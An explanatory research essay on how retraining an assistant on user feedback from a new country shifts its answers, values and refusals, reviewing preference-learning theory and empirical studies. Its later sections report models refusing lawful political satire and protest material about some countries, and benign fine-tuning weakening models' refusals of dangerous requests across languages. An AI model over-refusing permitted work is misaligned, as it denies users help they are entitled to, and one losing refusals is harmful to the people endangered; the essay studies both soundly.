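The result also depends on the reference model. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that the trained model reproduces the pooled preferences only if τ = 1 and the reference model favours neither answer. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) In their tests on two small open models, the reference model often found one of two replies far more probable than the other. If Hanna's reference model gave the direct draft 90% of the time, the tipping point at τ = 0.1 would move from 40%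 to about 51%. At τ = 1, the trained model would still give the direct draft 69% of the time even if every vote came from Ethiopia. A heavy penalty therefore makes the change more gradual but also keeps the model closer to its old default.

Without a penalty, the model gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model gives each answer in proportion to its support. On the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, this change reduced a measure of the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

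If a model mixes its drafts in proportion to the vote, it still sometimes writes the one the minority prefers, but this does little for someone who sees a single reply. At a 35% Ethiopian share, always writing the direct draft matches 52.5% of users' choices. Mixing the drafts matches only 50.1%, because many people receive the draft that somebody else wanted.

### When the prompt reveals the country

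The reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Suppose that Ethiopians always write in Amharic and everyone else writes in English. The votes on Amharic prompts then favour the indirect draft by 80% to 20%, and the votes on English prompts favour the direct one by 70% to 30%. A model flexible enough to treat the two languages separately will learn to answer indirectly in Amharic and directly in English, whatever Ethiopia's share of the votes, so adding Ethiopian users need not change the replies everyone else gets. A mention of Addis Ababa or of the birr, Ethiopia's currency, could also help the model distinguish the two groups.

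In practice, some Ethiopians will write in English and mention nothing local. Suppose Ethiopians cast half of all votes. If two thirds of their votes are on Amharic prompts, they supply 25% of the votes on English prompts, and a model trained with τ = 0.1 still gives the direct draft in English 95% of the time. Ethiopians who write in English then get the old users' default. If only one sixth of their votes are on Amharic prompts, they supply 45% of the votes on English prompts, and the model gives the direct draft in English only 25% of the time, to users in both Ohio and Addis Ababa. The tipping point therefore depends on each group's share of the votes on prompts that look alike. The same problem arises in other languages, since a request in Spanish could come from Madrid or Mexico City.

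Even when two populations speak different languages, a model may not learn separate answers for them, because one set of weights handles every language. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) used English data to push two models towards particular political views, and their opinions shifted in all five languages tested, mostly without significant differences between languages. The paper also mentions earlier work in which cultural training did produce differences between languages, so the spillover may depend on the subject. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) shows that spillover can also run towards English. Its method carries preferences from English into other languages, and training on those languages improved the English answers as well.

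Existing models also respond unevenly to clues about a user's culture. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared answers in English and Chinese on Hofstede's dimensions, a common scheme for comparing national cultures, and found that GPT and DeepSeek each differed significantly between the languages on only two. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Claude gave more collectivist answers to a prompt in the user's native language than to the same prompt in English with the same stated country, whereas Gemini seemed to treat the native language as a sign that the user valued autonomy. According to *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), models can also work out where someone comes from and still not use that information in the reply.

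None of these studies trained a model on votes from users in two countries, so they suggest that spillover is likely but don't show how large it would be after a launch.

A new country may also supply too little data for the model to learn a separate answer. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for telling real disagreement from careless labelling. Its simulations varied the size of a minority from 10% to 50% of raters and the number of raters per item from 3 to 15. The smaller the minority, the more ratings the method needed to recover its opinion, partly because many items had no minority rater. If a tenth of raters belong to the minority and three random people rate each item, 73% of items get no minority rater. With fifteen raters, 21% still get none. A model trained on few Amharic votes about letters to uncles will probably rely on what it learned from English ones.

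### With more than two answers, the majority can lose

An assistant can write far more than two letters to Hanna's uncle, and a single set of scores often can't reproduce every pooled win rate at once. Bradley-Terry training then settles on the closest fit, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how that fit ranks the answers. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", and a rater's country is an example. They proved that training on pooled votes ranks answers by their Borda count:

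$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here p(a,b) is the chance that a random rater from the pool prefers answer a to answer b, and 𝒜 is the set of possible answers. The name comes from an old voting rule in which every voter ranks the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes randomly chosen pairs, unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to DPO.

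*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five like blue best. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

The blue supporters could fix this by pretending to like red least, which would give blue 6 points, green 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand the rule have this incentive to misreport their preferences.

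The ranking an assistant learns can depend on which drafts the model happens to offer. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about two answers, and a third answer makes up 2% of those shown to raters. Raising its share to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. They also tested for the effect on 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys, using estimated rewards for groups of respondents. Changing how often each option appeared altered the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top choice for 9%. A model's default could therefore flip because a new release writes different drafts, even if its users and their tastes stay the same.

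The comparison with elections has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast range of possible answers and changes as the data come in.

Borda counts also don't measure how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college, most of them from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so training removes the information. Suppose a paragraph about the grants makes 80 students worse off by 1 unit each and 20 students better off by 10 units each. Including it produces a net benefit of 120 units, but the students would vote against it 80 to 20. Ethiopian users could be in the same position as the low-income students if a blunt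 letter can damage a family relationship in Addis Ababa, while an indirect one only wastes a minute of an Ohio user's time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that sees only anonymous comparisons can always recover the average benefit. They don't treat this as a reason to give intense preferences unlimited weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. When the disagreement is only random noise that affects all answers alike, the Borda ranking still agrees with the average benefit.

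In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average benefit users can lose. They describe the reward model as a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's votes, and compare what users get from a model trained to please this user with the best achievable average benefit. If real users pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and each user supplies one comparison, any method delivers at most about 40% of the achievable benefit in some cases.

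Standard training can do worse than that. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in a head-to-head vote. In the colour example, it would pick blue. In Hanna's case, with only two drafts, it would still choose the one the majority prefers, so Ethiopians would remain outvoted until they reached 40%.

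### Modelling the disagreement

A 50–50 split in users' votes could mean that everyone is choosing at random, that two camps hold firm opposite views, or that nobody cares and the interface made them pick. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous either-or votes can't distinguish these cases, however many the developer collects. Asking the same person twice reveals the stable part of the disagreement, and letting people abstain reveals indifference.

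In the two-population example, asking people the same question twice can reveal that the populations differ. At the tipping point, two randomly chosen users disagree 50% of the time. If each existing user picks the direct draft with probability 70% and each Ethiopian with probability 20%, a randomly chosen user asked twice gives different answers 38% of the time. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference between the populations, and the developer can measure it without knowing anyone's country. Ordinary feedback buttons don't collect repeated answers from the same person to the same question. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data.

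Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which for the reward model. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts. With the new method, judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method could flag both of Hanna's drafts as contested, but it wouldn't identify who objects to which.

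MixDPO lets the strength of preferences vary from one comparison to the next. Imai and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on PRISM, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of a model given only supervised fine-tuning. The PRISM-trained model won 51.1% of the time with ordinary DPO and 62.3% with one version of MixDPO. On the Anthropic data, the same version did worse than DPO, at 58.2% against 69.3%. The method assumes that raters share one idea of quality and differ only in how strongly they respond to it, so it can't represent two populations that want opposite answers.

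Training one model to represent both populations requires some information about who is voting. Shirali and colleagues simulated three groups who wanted long, short and medium-length text, and trained Llama-3-8B on their choices. With anonymous votes, DPO's ranking agreed with the groups' average reward in 67.4% of test cases. Keeping only votes on which all three groups agreed raised this modestly, to 71.7%, but required a lot of extra labelling. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead compares each reward with the past rewards of users who have similar preferences, which stops the majority's scores from dominating everyone else's.

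*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diversity can end up choosing one acceptable answer and discarding the others. Separate models for each country would avoid this, but they would cost more and would assume that people in the same country agree. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) explores a reward model that infers a new person's preferences from a few of their choices. If this worked for Hanna, the model would use her past choices instead of a country label, and an Ethiopian who preferred the blunt letter could get it.

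## Do values and cultural defaults move when the training data change country?

A model's values and cultural defaults can change when its training data come from a new country, but the content of the data matters more than their origin. Training on fewer than ten thousand pairs of answers moved one small model from neutral on abortion to firmly opposed, because researchers had written the two answers in each pair to disagree about a value. Standard preference data moved the same model's stances much less. Models trained on Indian-language text still answer questions about values more like Americans than like Indians.

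All of these results come from models that anyone can download and retrain, and most of those models are small. None of the experiments used ordinary chats from users in a new country.

### How researchers measure a model's values

Asking a model outright whether it supports something works badly, because models tend to agree with whatever the question proposes and real users seldom ask that way. Researchers therefore collect longer answers and classify them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, took 550 questions from PRISM's conversations, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and the team averaged these probabilities. If v is the average for stance s on topic T, the effect of a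 stage of training is

$$M_s(T) = v_{\text{after}}(T)_s - v_{\text{before}}(T)_s$$

A value of 0.38 for "neutral" means that neutral answers became 38 percentage points more common. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

This method shows whether a model's answers have changed, but not whether they have moved closer to the views of any real population. To test that, researchers compare the answers with a survey. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models to imagine putting a topic to ten random people and write down the replies. The score is the share of clear replies that are in favour, so seven in favour, one against and two unclear gives 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers then checked whether the topics that scored high in Danish were also the ones that Danes favour in the World Values Survey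 and its European counterpart.

Such comparisons can make a model seem to match a country's views better than it does. Across the countries that Rystrøm and colleagues studied, most correlations between two populations' views were between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that reproduced American opinion perfectly would also seem to match Danish opinion fairly well. Telling which country's views a model reflects requires questions on which the two countries disagree.

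A stance on immigration is also somewhat different from a cultural default, such as how a model writes to somebody's uncle. Tests that pose a dilemma and ask for a decision come closer to measuring such defaults, but they make the choice explicit, which Hanna's request for a text message did not.

### Imitating chat logs copies the old assistant

Bhatia and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion weights, saving copies throughout. They trained some models on the English part of WildChat, the collection of real chats with OpenAI models, and others on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. On immigration, training the three-billion-weight Llama on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the share of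 neutral answers by only 0.01 and the share of supportive answers by 0.15.

The models had picked up the attitudes in the answers they imitated, though nobody assembled WildChat or Alpaca to teach a position on immigration. Of the WildChat conversations that touched on the test topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's examples were supportive.

The model trained on WildChat did not learn the users' opinions. The researchers examined 500 of the neutral conversations more closely and found that 62% were neutral because the assistant had declined to take part, as GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the replies, often did. A developer who fine-tuned on Ethiopian chats in this way would teach the next model about Ethiopian topics, names and phrasing, but the replies would still carry the values of the assistant that wrote them. If human reviewers had rewritten the replies, the model would learn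 the reviewers' values instead, probably quickly.

### Preference optimisation needs answers that disagree

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, PPO (a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning with a reward model) and SimPO (a method similar to DPO that uses no reference model). They describe the resulting changes as minimal. That is fair for abortion, where UltraFeedback raised support by between 0.05 and 0.11, but less so for action on climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

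In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or wording. The same problem limits what models can learn from users' ratings. To find out whether the data or the methods were responsible, the team had a larger model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. In one run the supportive answer always counted as preferred, and in another the opposing answer did. The results below are for the small Llama after it had been trained on WildChat.

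| Topic | Method | Change in support when supportive answers win | Change in opposition when opposing answers win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| | DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| | SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| | DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| | SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | PPO | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| | DPO | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| | SimPO | +0.24 | +0.02 |

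DPO can overturn what fine-tuning established when the answers it compares clearly disagree. The starting point still matters on some topics. For the death penalty, for example, DPO added 0.81 to opposition but only 0.30 to support.

The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. They suggest that SimPO changes the model less than DPO because it stops widening the gap between answers once the preferred one leads by a set margin. But they also ran DPO with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) twenty times that of the other two, which alone could explain much of the difference. A developer also can't assume that PPO will keep a model's values stable, because in models that had started from Alpaca, PPO raised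 opposition to immigration by 0.37 and DPO by only 0.26. The paper prints the same changes for a Llama and a Qwen model here, though, so one set is probably a copying error.

### Turning a survey into training data

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs tied to specific countries, unlike the synthetic pairs in that experiment. The team made them from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions, those about how people ought to behave or what they should aim for. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as attending religious services. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.

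For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model read the person's demographic details and survey answers, then wrote five situations in which that person might ask an assistant for advice. Each situation had one reply the person should like and one they should dislike. A second prompt expanded both replies to the usual length. In one example, a Brazilian woman in her fifties asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions at her factory. The preferred reply advises her to report the hazards and protect her job, and the other urges her to stand with her coworkers. The instructions required the model to take sides. All the text is in English so that language couldn't cause differences between countries.

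The result is about 500,000 pairs of replies. They differ greatly from ordinary chat logs because the two replies in every pair give conflicting positions on a value.

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each version saw around 18,000 pairs. The team tested them against a different study, GLOBE, which surveyed about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies and scored each society on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and acceptance of hierarchy. The models answered 900 dilemmas, and an AI judge placed each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The error is the average distance between the model's mean score m and the country's score c:

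$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9} |m_d - c_d|$$

Training on Indian pairs cut the error against India's profile by 27.7%, from 1.30 to 0.94. Japan had the smallest reduction, at 15.7%. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, too little to rule out chance.

India is a fairly easy case because its profile is closer to the global average than Brazil's, so a model can score better on India partly by becoming more average. When the team repeated the test for Brazil on two Qwen models, the error fell by only 6.7% and 6.0%, though they hadn't tuned the training for those models.

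To check that the survey answers were responsible for the improvement, the researchers also generated 5,000 Indian pairs from invented personas instead of real respondents. These pairs cut the error by 7.0%, while the same number of survey-based pairs cut it by 18.1%. The real answers evidently contain information about Indians that a language model doesn't already reflect.

Some of the models' values barely changed, including their views on gender equality when averaged over the five countries. This may be because matching some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work, which safety training discourages. PLURAL doesn't filter such views out. If a respondent thought men had more right to a job, the data include arguments for that view.

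### What people made of the retrained models

The team also recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan. Of these, 104 compared replies from their country's retrained version and the original Llama, without knowing which was which, and chose the one more typical of values in their country. In a statistical model fitted to their choices, the retrained version had a 66% chance of being chosen overall, with 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The preference in Brazil could be due to chance.

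These percentages probably overstate what a user would notice, because the evaluators saw only dilemmas from the 36 where the two models' automatic scores differed most. The evaluators in India and Brazil were also mainly young men. Users may not want the reply that is typical of their country. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society stresses harmony but that they cared more about individual expression.

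The other 72 evaluators took part in a comparison more relevant to a launch. Agarwal and colleagues had trained rival models on Community Alignment, Meta's dataset of real people's choices between deliberately varied replies to prompts they had written themselves. The dataset provided nearly 54,000 training examples for India and 33,000 for Brazil. Training on this data moved the model moderately closer to India's profile but no closer to Brazil's. Indian evaluators preferred the PLURAL version with a probability of 62%, while Brazilians were split almost evenly.

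Choices by real people therefore changed the model less than a smaller number of synthetic pairs did, even though the replies were unusually varied. Ordinary ratings would presumably change it even less.

### Country models that end up alike

Each of the five PLURAL models moved towards its own country, but they stayed close to one another. The average distance was 0.494 between the countries' GLOBE profiles and 0.089 between the models, about 18% as much. When the models were trained to imitate the preferred replies instead of with DPO, that share was 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The models' closeness therefore comes at least partly from the training method.

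Plain survey answers can blur countries even more. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained small add-ons to a model, called adapters, for ten cultures, using questions and answers from the World Values Survey. They then had every adapter judge whether texts from each culture were offensive. If the Korean adapter has learned something specifically Korean, it should do best on Korean texts. Their measure of distinctiveness is

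$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

where M_ji is the score of culture j's adapter on culture i's texts. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the best adapter scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75. A D of 1 means that every adapter wins at home.

Llama's D was 0.76 with survey data alone. Adding short scenarios that show etiquette norms in specific situations raised it to 0.89. The other two models gained much less, from 0.81 to 0.83 for Gemma and from 0.92 to 0.94 for Qwen. Adding Wikipedia articles as well lowered Llama's D back to 0.76.

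Survey training also roughly halved the share of unusable answers from the chat version of Llama, from 21.2% to 10.8%, while its average score on the task fell slightly. The model got better at answering in the required form, but not at judging what offends people. Anyone who compares a model before and after training on a new country's data could easily mistake more usable answers for better judgment.

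### The annotators' country or their language?

Data from Ethiopian users brings their values and their language together. Jinnai (2024) tried to separate the two in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, starting with two collections of short sentences labelled as morally acceptable or wrong. Crowdworkers in Japan supplied one collection, and English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain supplied the other. Jinnai machine-translated each collection into the other language and used DPO to train three Japanese models on each of the four versions. The table shows how often the models then agreed with Japanese moral judgements.

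| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt only) | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Japanese annotators, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese annotators, translated into English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| Western annotators, translated into Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| Western annotators, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

Training on Japanese moral judgements written in English improved all three models' performance on Japanese morality more than training on Western judgements written in Japanese. The margin was 19 points for CALM2 but less than one point for Swallow, which was built on Llama, a model trained heavily on English. The Japanese training and test sentences came from the same collection, so they shared topics and phrasing as well as morals.

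A second test gives more reason to doubt that the models were learning Japanese values. Jinnai translated real users' English prompts into Japanese, had CALM2 write two replies to each, and used a reward model to choose between them. Only about 0.4% of the reward model's training data was Japanese. Training on its choices raised CALM2's agreement with Japanese moral judgements from 55.6% to 72.1%, a higher score than training on the translated Japanese judgements had produced. Since CALM2 started close to chance, much of the improvement must have come from getting better at answering such questions in general.

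Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) found a related problem in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, using mT5, a small model that fills in missing words. They trained it on passages from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian, and on English news, then tested it on 237 statements from the World Values Survey in the same languages or 13 others. The training flipped between 7% and 43% of its answers. But on average only 14% of the flips were unique to one training language, and the amount of text mattered more than its language or source. Among the news outlets, Reuters, which is fairly neutral, tended to cause the most flips.

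Further training of almost any kind can therefore change a model's answers. A developer who finds that the model's values shifted after a launch should compare the new release with one trained on the same amount of extra data from existing users. Otherwise the developer may attribute a change to data from Ethiopia when more data from Ohio would also have caused it.

Both 2024 studies used models that are now obsolete and tests that reduce morality to a choice between two words. The later PLURAL experiment used open-ended dilemmas and supports Jinnai's main conclusion. Its training data were entirely in English but still moved models towards the values of five different countries.

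### Fluent but foreign

A model's language can also change while its values stay the same. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study led by the same researcher as PLURAL, compared six models built for India, such as Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, with six global ones, including GPT-4o. The test included 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. The Indian models were no closer to Indian values than the global models were, and an average American respondent was closer than any of them. Some were further from Indian values than the global models they were built on.

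The researchers then asked 115 Indians to write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and to write an email asking a boss for time off. As they wrote, they got suggestions from either an Indian or a global model. Both kinds of model pushed the writing towards Western habits or towards an outsider's picture of India. Asking the models in various ways to draw on Indian culture made little difference to the survey results.

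Better command of a language doesn't reliably help either. Rystrøm and colleagues found that in Google's Gemma family, models with stronger language skills matched local opinion better in all four languages tested. They found no consistent link in OpenAI's models or in OLMo, an open model family from the research institute AI2. An assistant's Amharic could improve with every release while its default style for a letter to an elder stayed the same.

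One reason may be that the data used in later stages of training contains little about culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, used a language model to tag 5.6 million examples from public datasets.

| Dataset | Used for | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 12% |
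| UltraFeedback | Preference optimisation | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | Record of real users' chats | 24% |

The amount of cultural material drops sharply after pretraining, which is easy to explain, since mathematics alone makes up about 42% of the tagged fine-tuning prompts. The researchers describe the decline as consistent, but the preference data contain more cultural material than the fine-tuning data, and one dataset per stage is weak evidence of a trend. The tags are also rough, since human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural.

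Cultural content makes up twice as large a share of real chats as of the fine-tuning set, so adding more chats should restore some of it. But most of what they restored would be facts, food, holidays and translation. Cohere Labs' *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, suggests that this is why models do reasonably well on cultural trivia and worse on unspoken norms.

Sahu and colleagues gained little by selecting cultural training data. They trained a small multilingual model further on the 15% of a fine-tuning set that had cultural tags. Its accuracy on etiquette questions rose by 0.2 points, and its accuracy in mathematics fell by 5.0. In a separate test, they kept the whole dataset and labelled the examples by culture, place and topic. Accuracy on etiquette was 8.0 points higher than after training on the same data without labels, and accuracy in mathematics didn't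 fall. The labels added no cultural examples, but they indicated which examples belonged together.

### Which user data could carry values

Values changed most when the training data included an answer the model wouldn't have given, marked as the better one. Most chats and ratings from a new country don't include such examples, and would mainly change a model's topics, phrasing and style.

Hanna's correction is an exception, because her two drafts differ on how to treat an uncle. As a training pair, they would look much like an entry in PLURAL. Such pairs are surely rare, but a developer with many users could still collect enough of them. In the Indian test, 5,000 pairs produced about two thirds of the improvement that the full 18,000 did. If one Ethiopian chat in 500 contained such a correction (an invented figure), 2.5 million chats would give the developer 5,000 pairs.

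PLURAL, however, trained its models only on those 5,000 pairs. A real retraining run would mix them with far more pairs about code, homework and images, many of them from people who would have sent the first draft.

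## Do refusals move too?

Refusals can weaken even when the new training data is harmless. In experiments on small models, training on about a thousand ordinary questions and answers made some models far more likely to comply with dangerous requests, and the effect could spread to languages missing from the data. Legal demands tend to increase refusals. Chinese models, which need government approval before release, refuse many lawful political requests about China, even in English. No published study tracks how a commercial assistant's refusals change when it launches in a new country.

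### Why refusals are easy to lose

A model learns to refuse in the same stages of training that shape its other behaviour. During supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate replies that turn down dangerous requests. During preference optimisation, it is trained with a reward model to favour those refusals over replies that help with the request. Many companies also run a separate filter that can block a prompt or reply whether or not the model refuses. Retraining on users' chats can change the refusals the model has learned, but it doesn't change the filter.

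Dangerous requests make up a small part of the data, so a few hundred labels can determine which ones the model refuses. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models directly on users' reactions in WildChat. In a sample of follow-up messages, 17% criticised the previous reply and 1% praised it. Some of the criticism came from users whose requests the assistant had rightly refused. The team used another model to find these cases and corrected 572 of about 186,000 labels (0.3%).

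Without those corrections, the smaller reward model scored a proper refusal above a dangerous answer only 28.5% of the time. With them, the figure rose to 90.4%, but on harmless requests, the rate at which it scored the helpful answer higher fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Training on raw reactions therefore risks a model that answers dangerous requests, but correcting them may make it refuse harmless ones.

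Other research confirms that people dislike refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites Pasch's 2025 analysis of votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate there from 36% to 8%. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated refusals lower than false answers. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised their average rating from 1.23 to 1.91, which was still below the rating for false answers.

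Ratings are also a poor guide to whether a refusal was justified. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people judged whether a reply was ethically appropriate largely by how the model responded and hardly at all by what the user was trying to do. They reacted worst to flat refusals and most mildly to partial help.

Some users leave after a refusal instead of complaining. Kireyev compared near-identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A company that trains its model to keep people talking could therefore teach it to refuse less. Kireyev's conversations were all in English, so we can't tell from them whether users in a new country mind refusals more than existing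 users do.

### Which refusals depend on the place

Developers intend some refusals, such as refusing to help with a murder, to apply everywhere. Others depend on local law or custom. For example, brewing beer at home is legal in Ohio but a crime in Saudi Arabia. If a user in Ethiopia asks about same-sex dating, the model may need to warn them that gay sex is illegal there, but refusing to answer would probably help nobody.

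In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked ten commercial models for material about leaders and governments in ten places for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Five of the places, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively punish criticism of the authorities. The models refused requests to justify or endorse violence about equally often for the restrictive places (92%) and the permissive ones (94%). But they refused requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical poem more often for the restrictive places (34%) than for the permissive ones (14%).

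The Board sent its requests in English from an Australian address to servers mostly in the United States, so the models were refusing an apparently Australian user something that was illegal only elsewhere. Refusal rates also differed greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the flyers and poems about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. Grok 4 Fast refused none, so developers can evidently avoid this pattern.

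Local law can't be the whole explanation either. Taiwan doesn't enforce laws against criticising the government, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of these requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. A general tendency to refuse requests about Chinese politics would produce the same result. The Board says it can't determine the cause. Researchers have measured political refusals much more thoroughly than refusals about religion, sexuality or alcohol.

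### What harmless training data does

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning a model on common, harmless datasets can weaken its safety training, though less than harmful data does. Researchers have since repeated the test in other languages.

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time, then gave each model 440 requests it should refuse. The table shows how often three of the models complied.

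| Model | Language of the new data | Complied in English, before and after | Complied in the new data's language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
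| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the loss carried over to English, and Portuguese and Hindi data caused a larger loss there than English data did. Qwen moved in the opposite direction, but it also became less willing to answer harmless requests, so it had probably just got worse. The strength of the training also matters. With a gentler setting, Gemma's compliance in English rose to between 37% and 45%.

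English tests can also miss the loss entirely. A larger Gemma model, with four billion weights, generally became more cautious in English after training on other languages, but the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many dangerous requests in Portuguese as before. Scores on a general knowledge test weren't a reliable warning either, since they could hold steady while the models' refusals changed.

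In these experiments, an automatic classifier decides which answers count as harmful, and it can misjudge answers from a model whose style has changed. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (*Lost in Refusal*, 2026) checked this with human readers. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They then tested it on 291 dangerous requests in those languages and in Swahili, which the training data didn't include.

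| Language | Refused, before and after | Answers flagged as unsafe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.1% → 65.8% | 6.9% → 7.8% |
| Korean | 59.8% → 49.5% | 5.2% → 17.9% |
| Chinese | 66.3% → 58.2% | 8.6% → 13.0% |
| Swahili | 50.9% → 41.6% | 6.2% → 6.5% |

Refusals fell in all four languages, but unsafe answers clearly rose only in Korean and Chinese. A model that stops refusing may write something vague or useless instead of giving dangerous help. Unsafe answers in Korean rose just as much when the team left Korean out of the training data.

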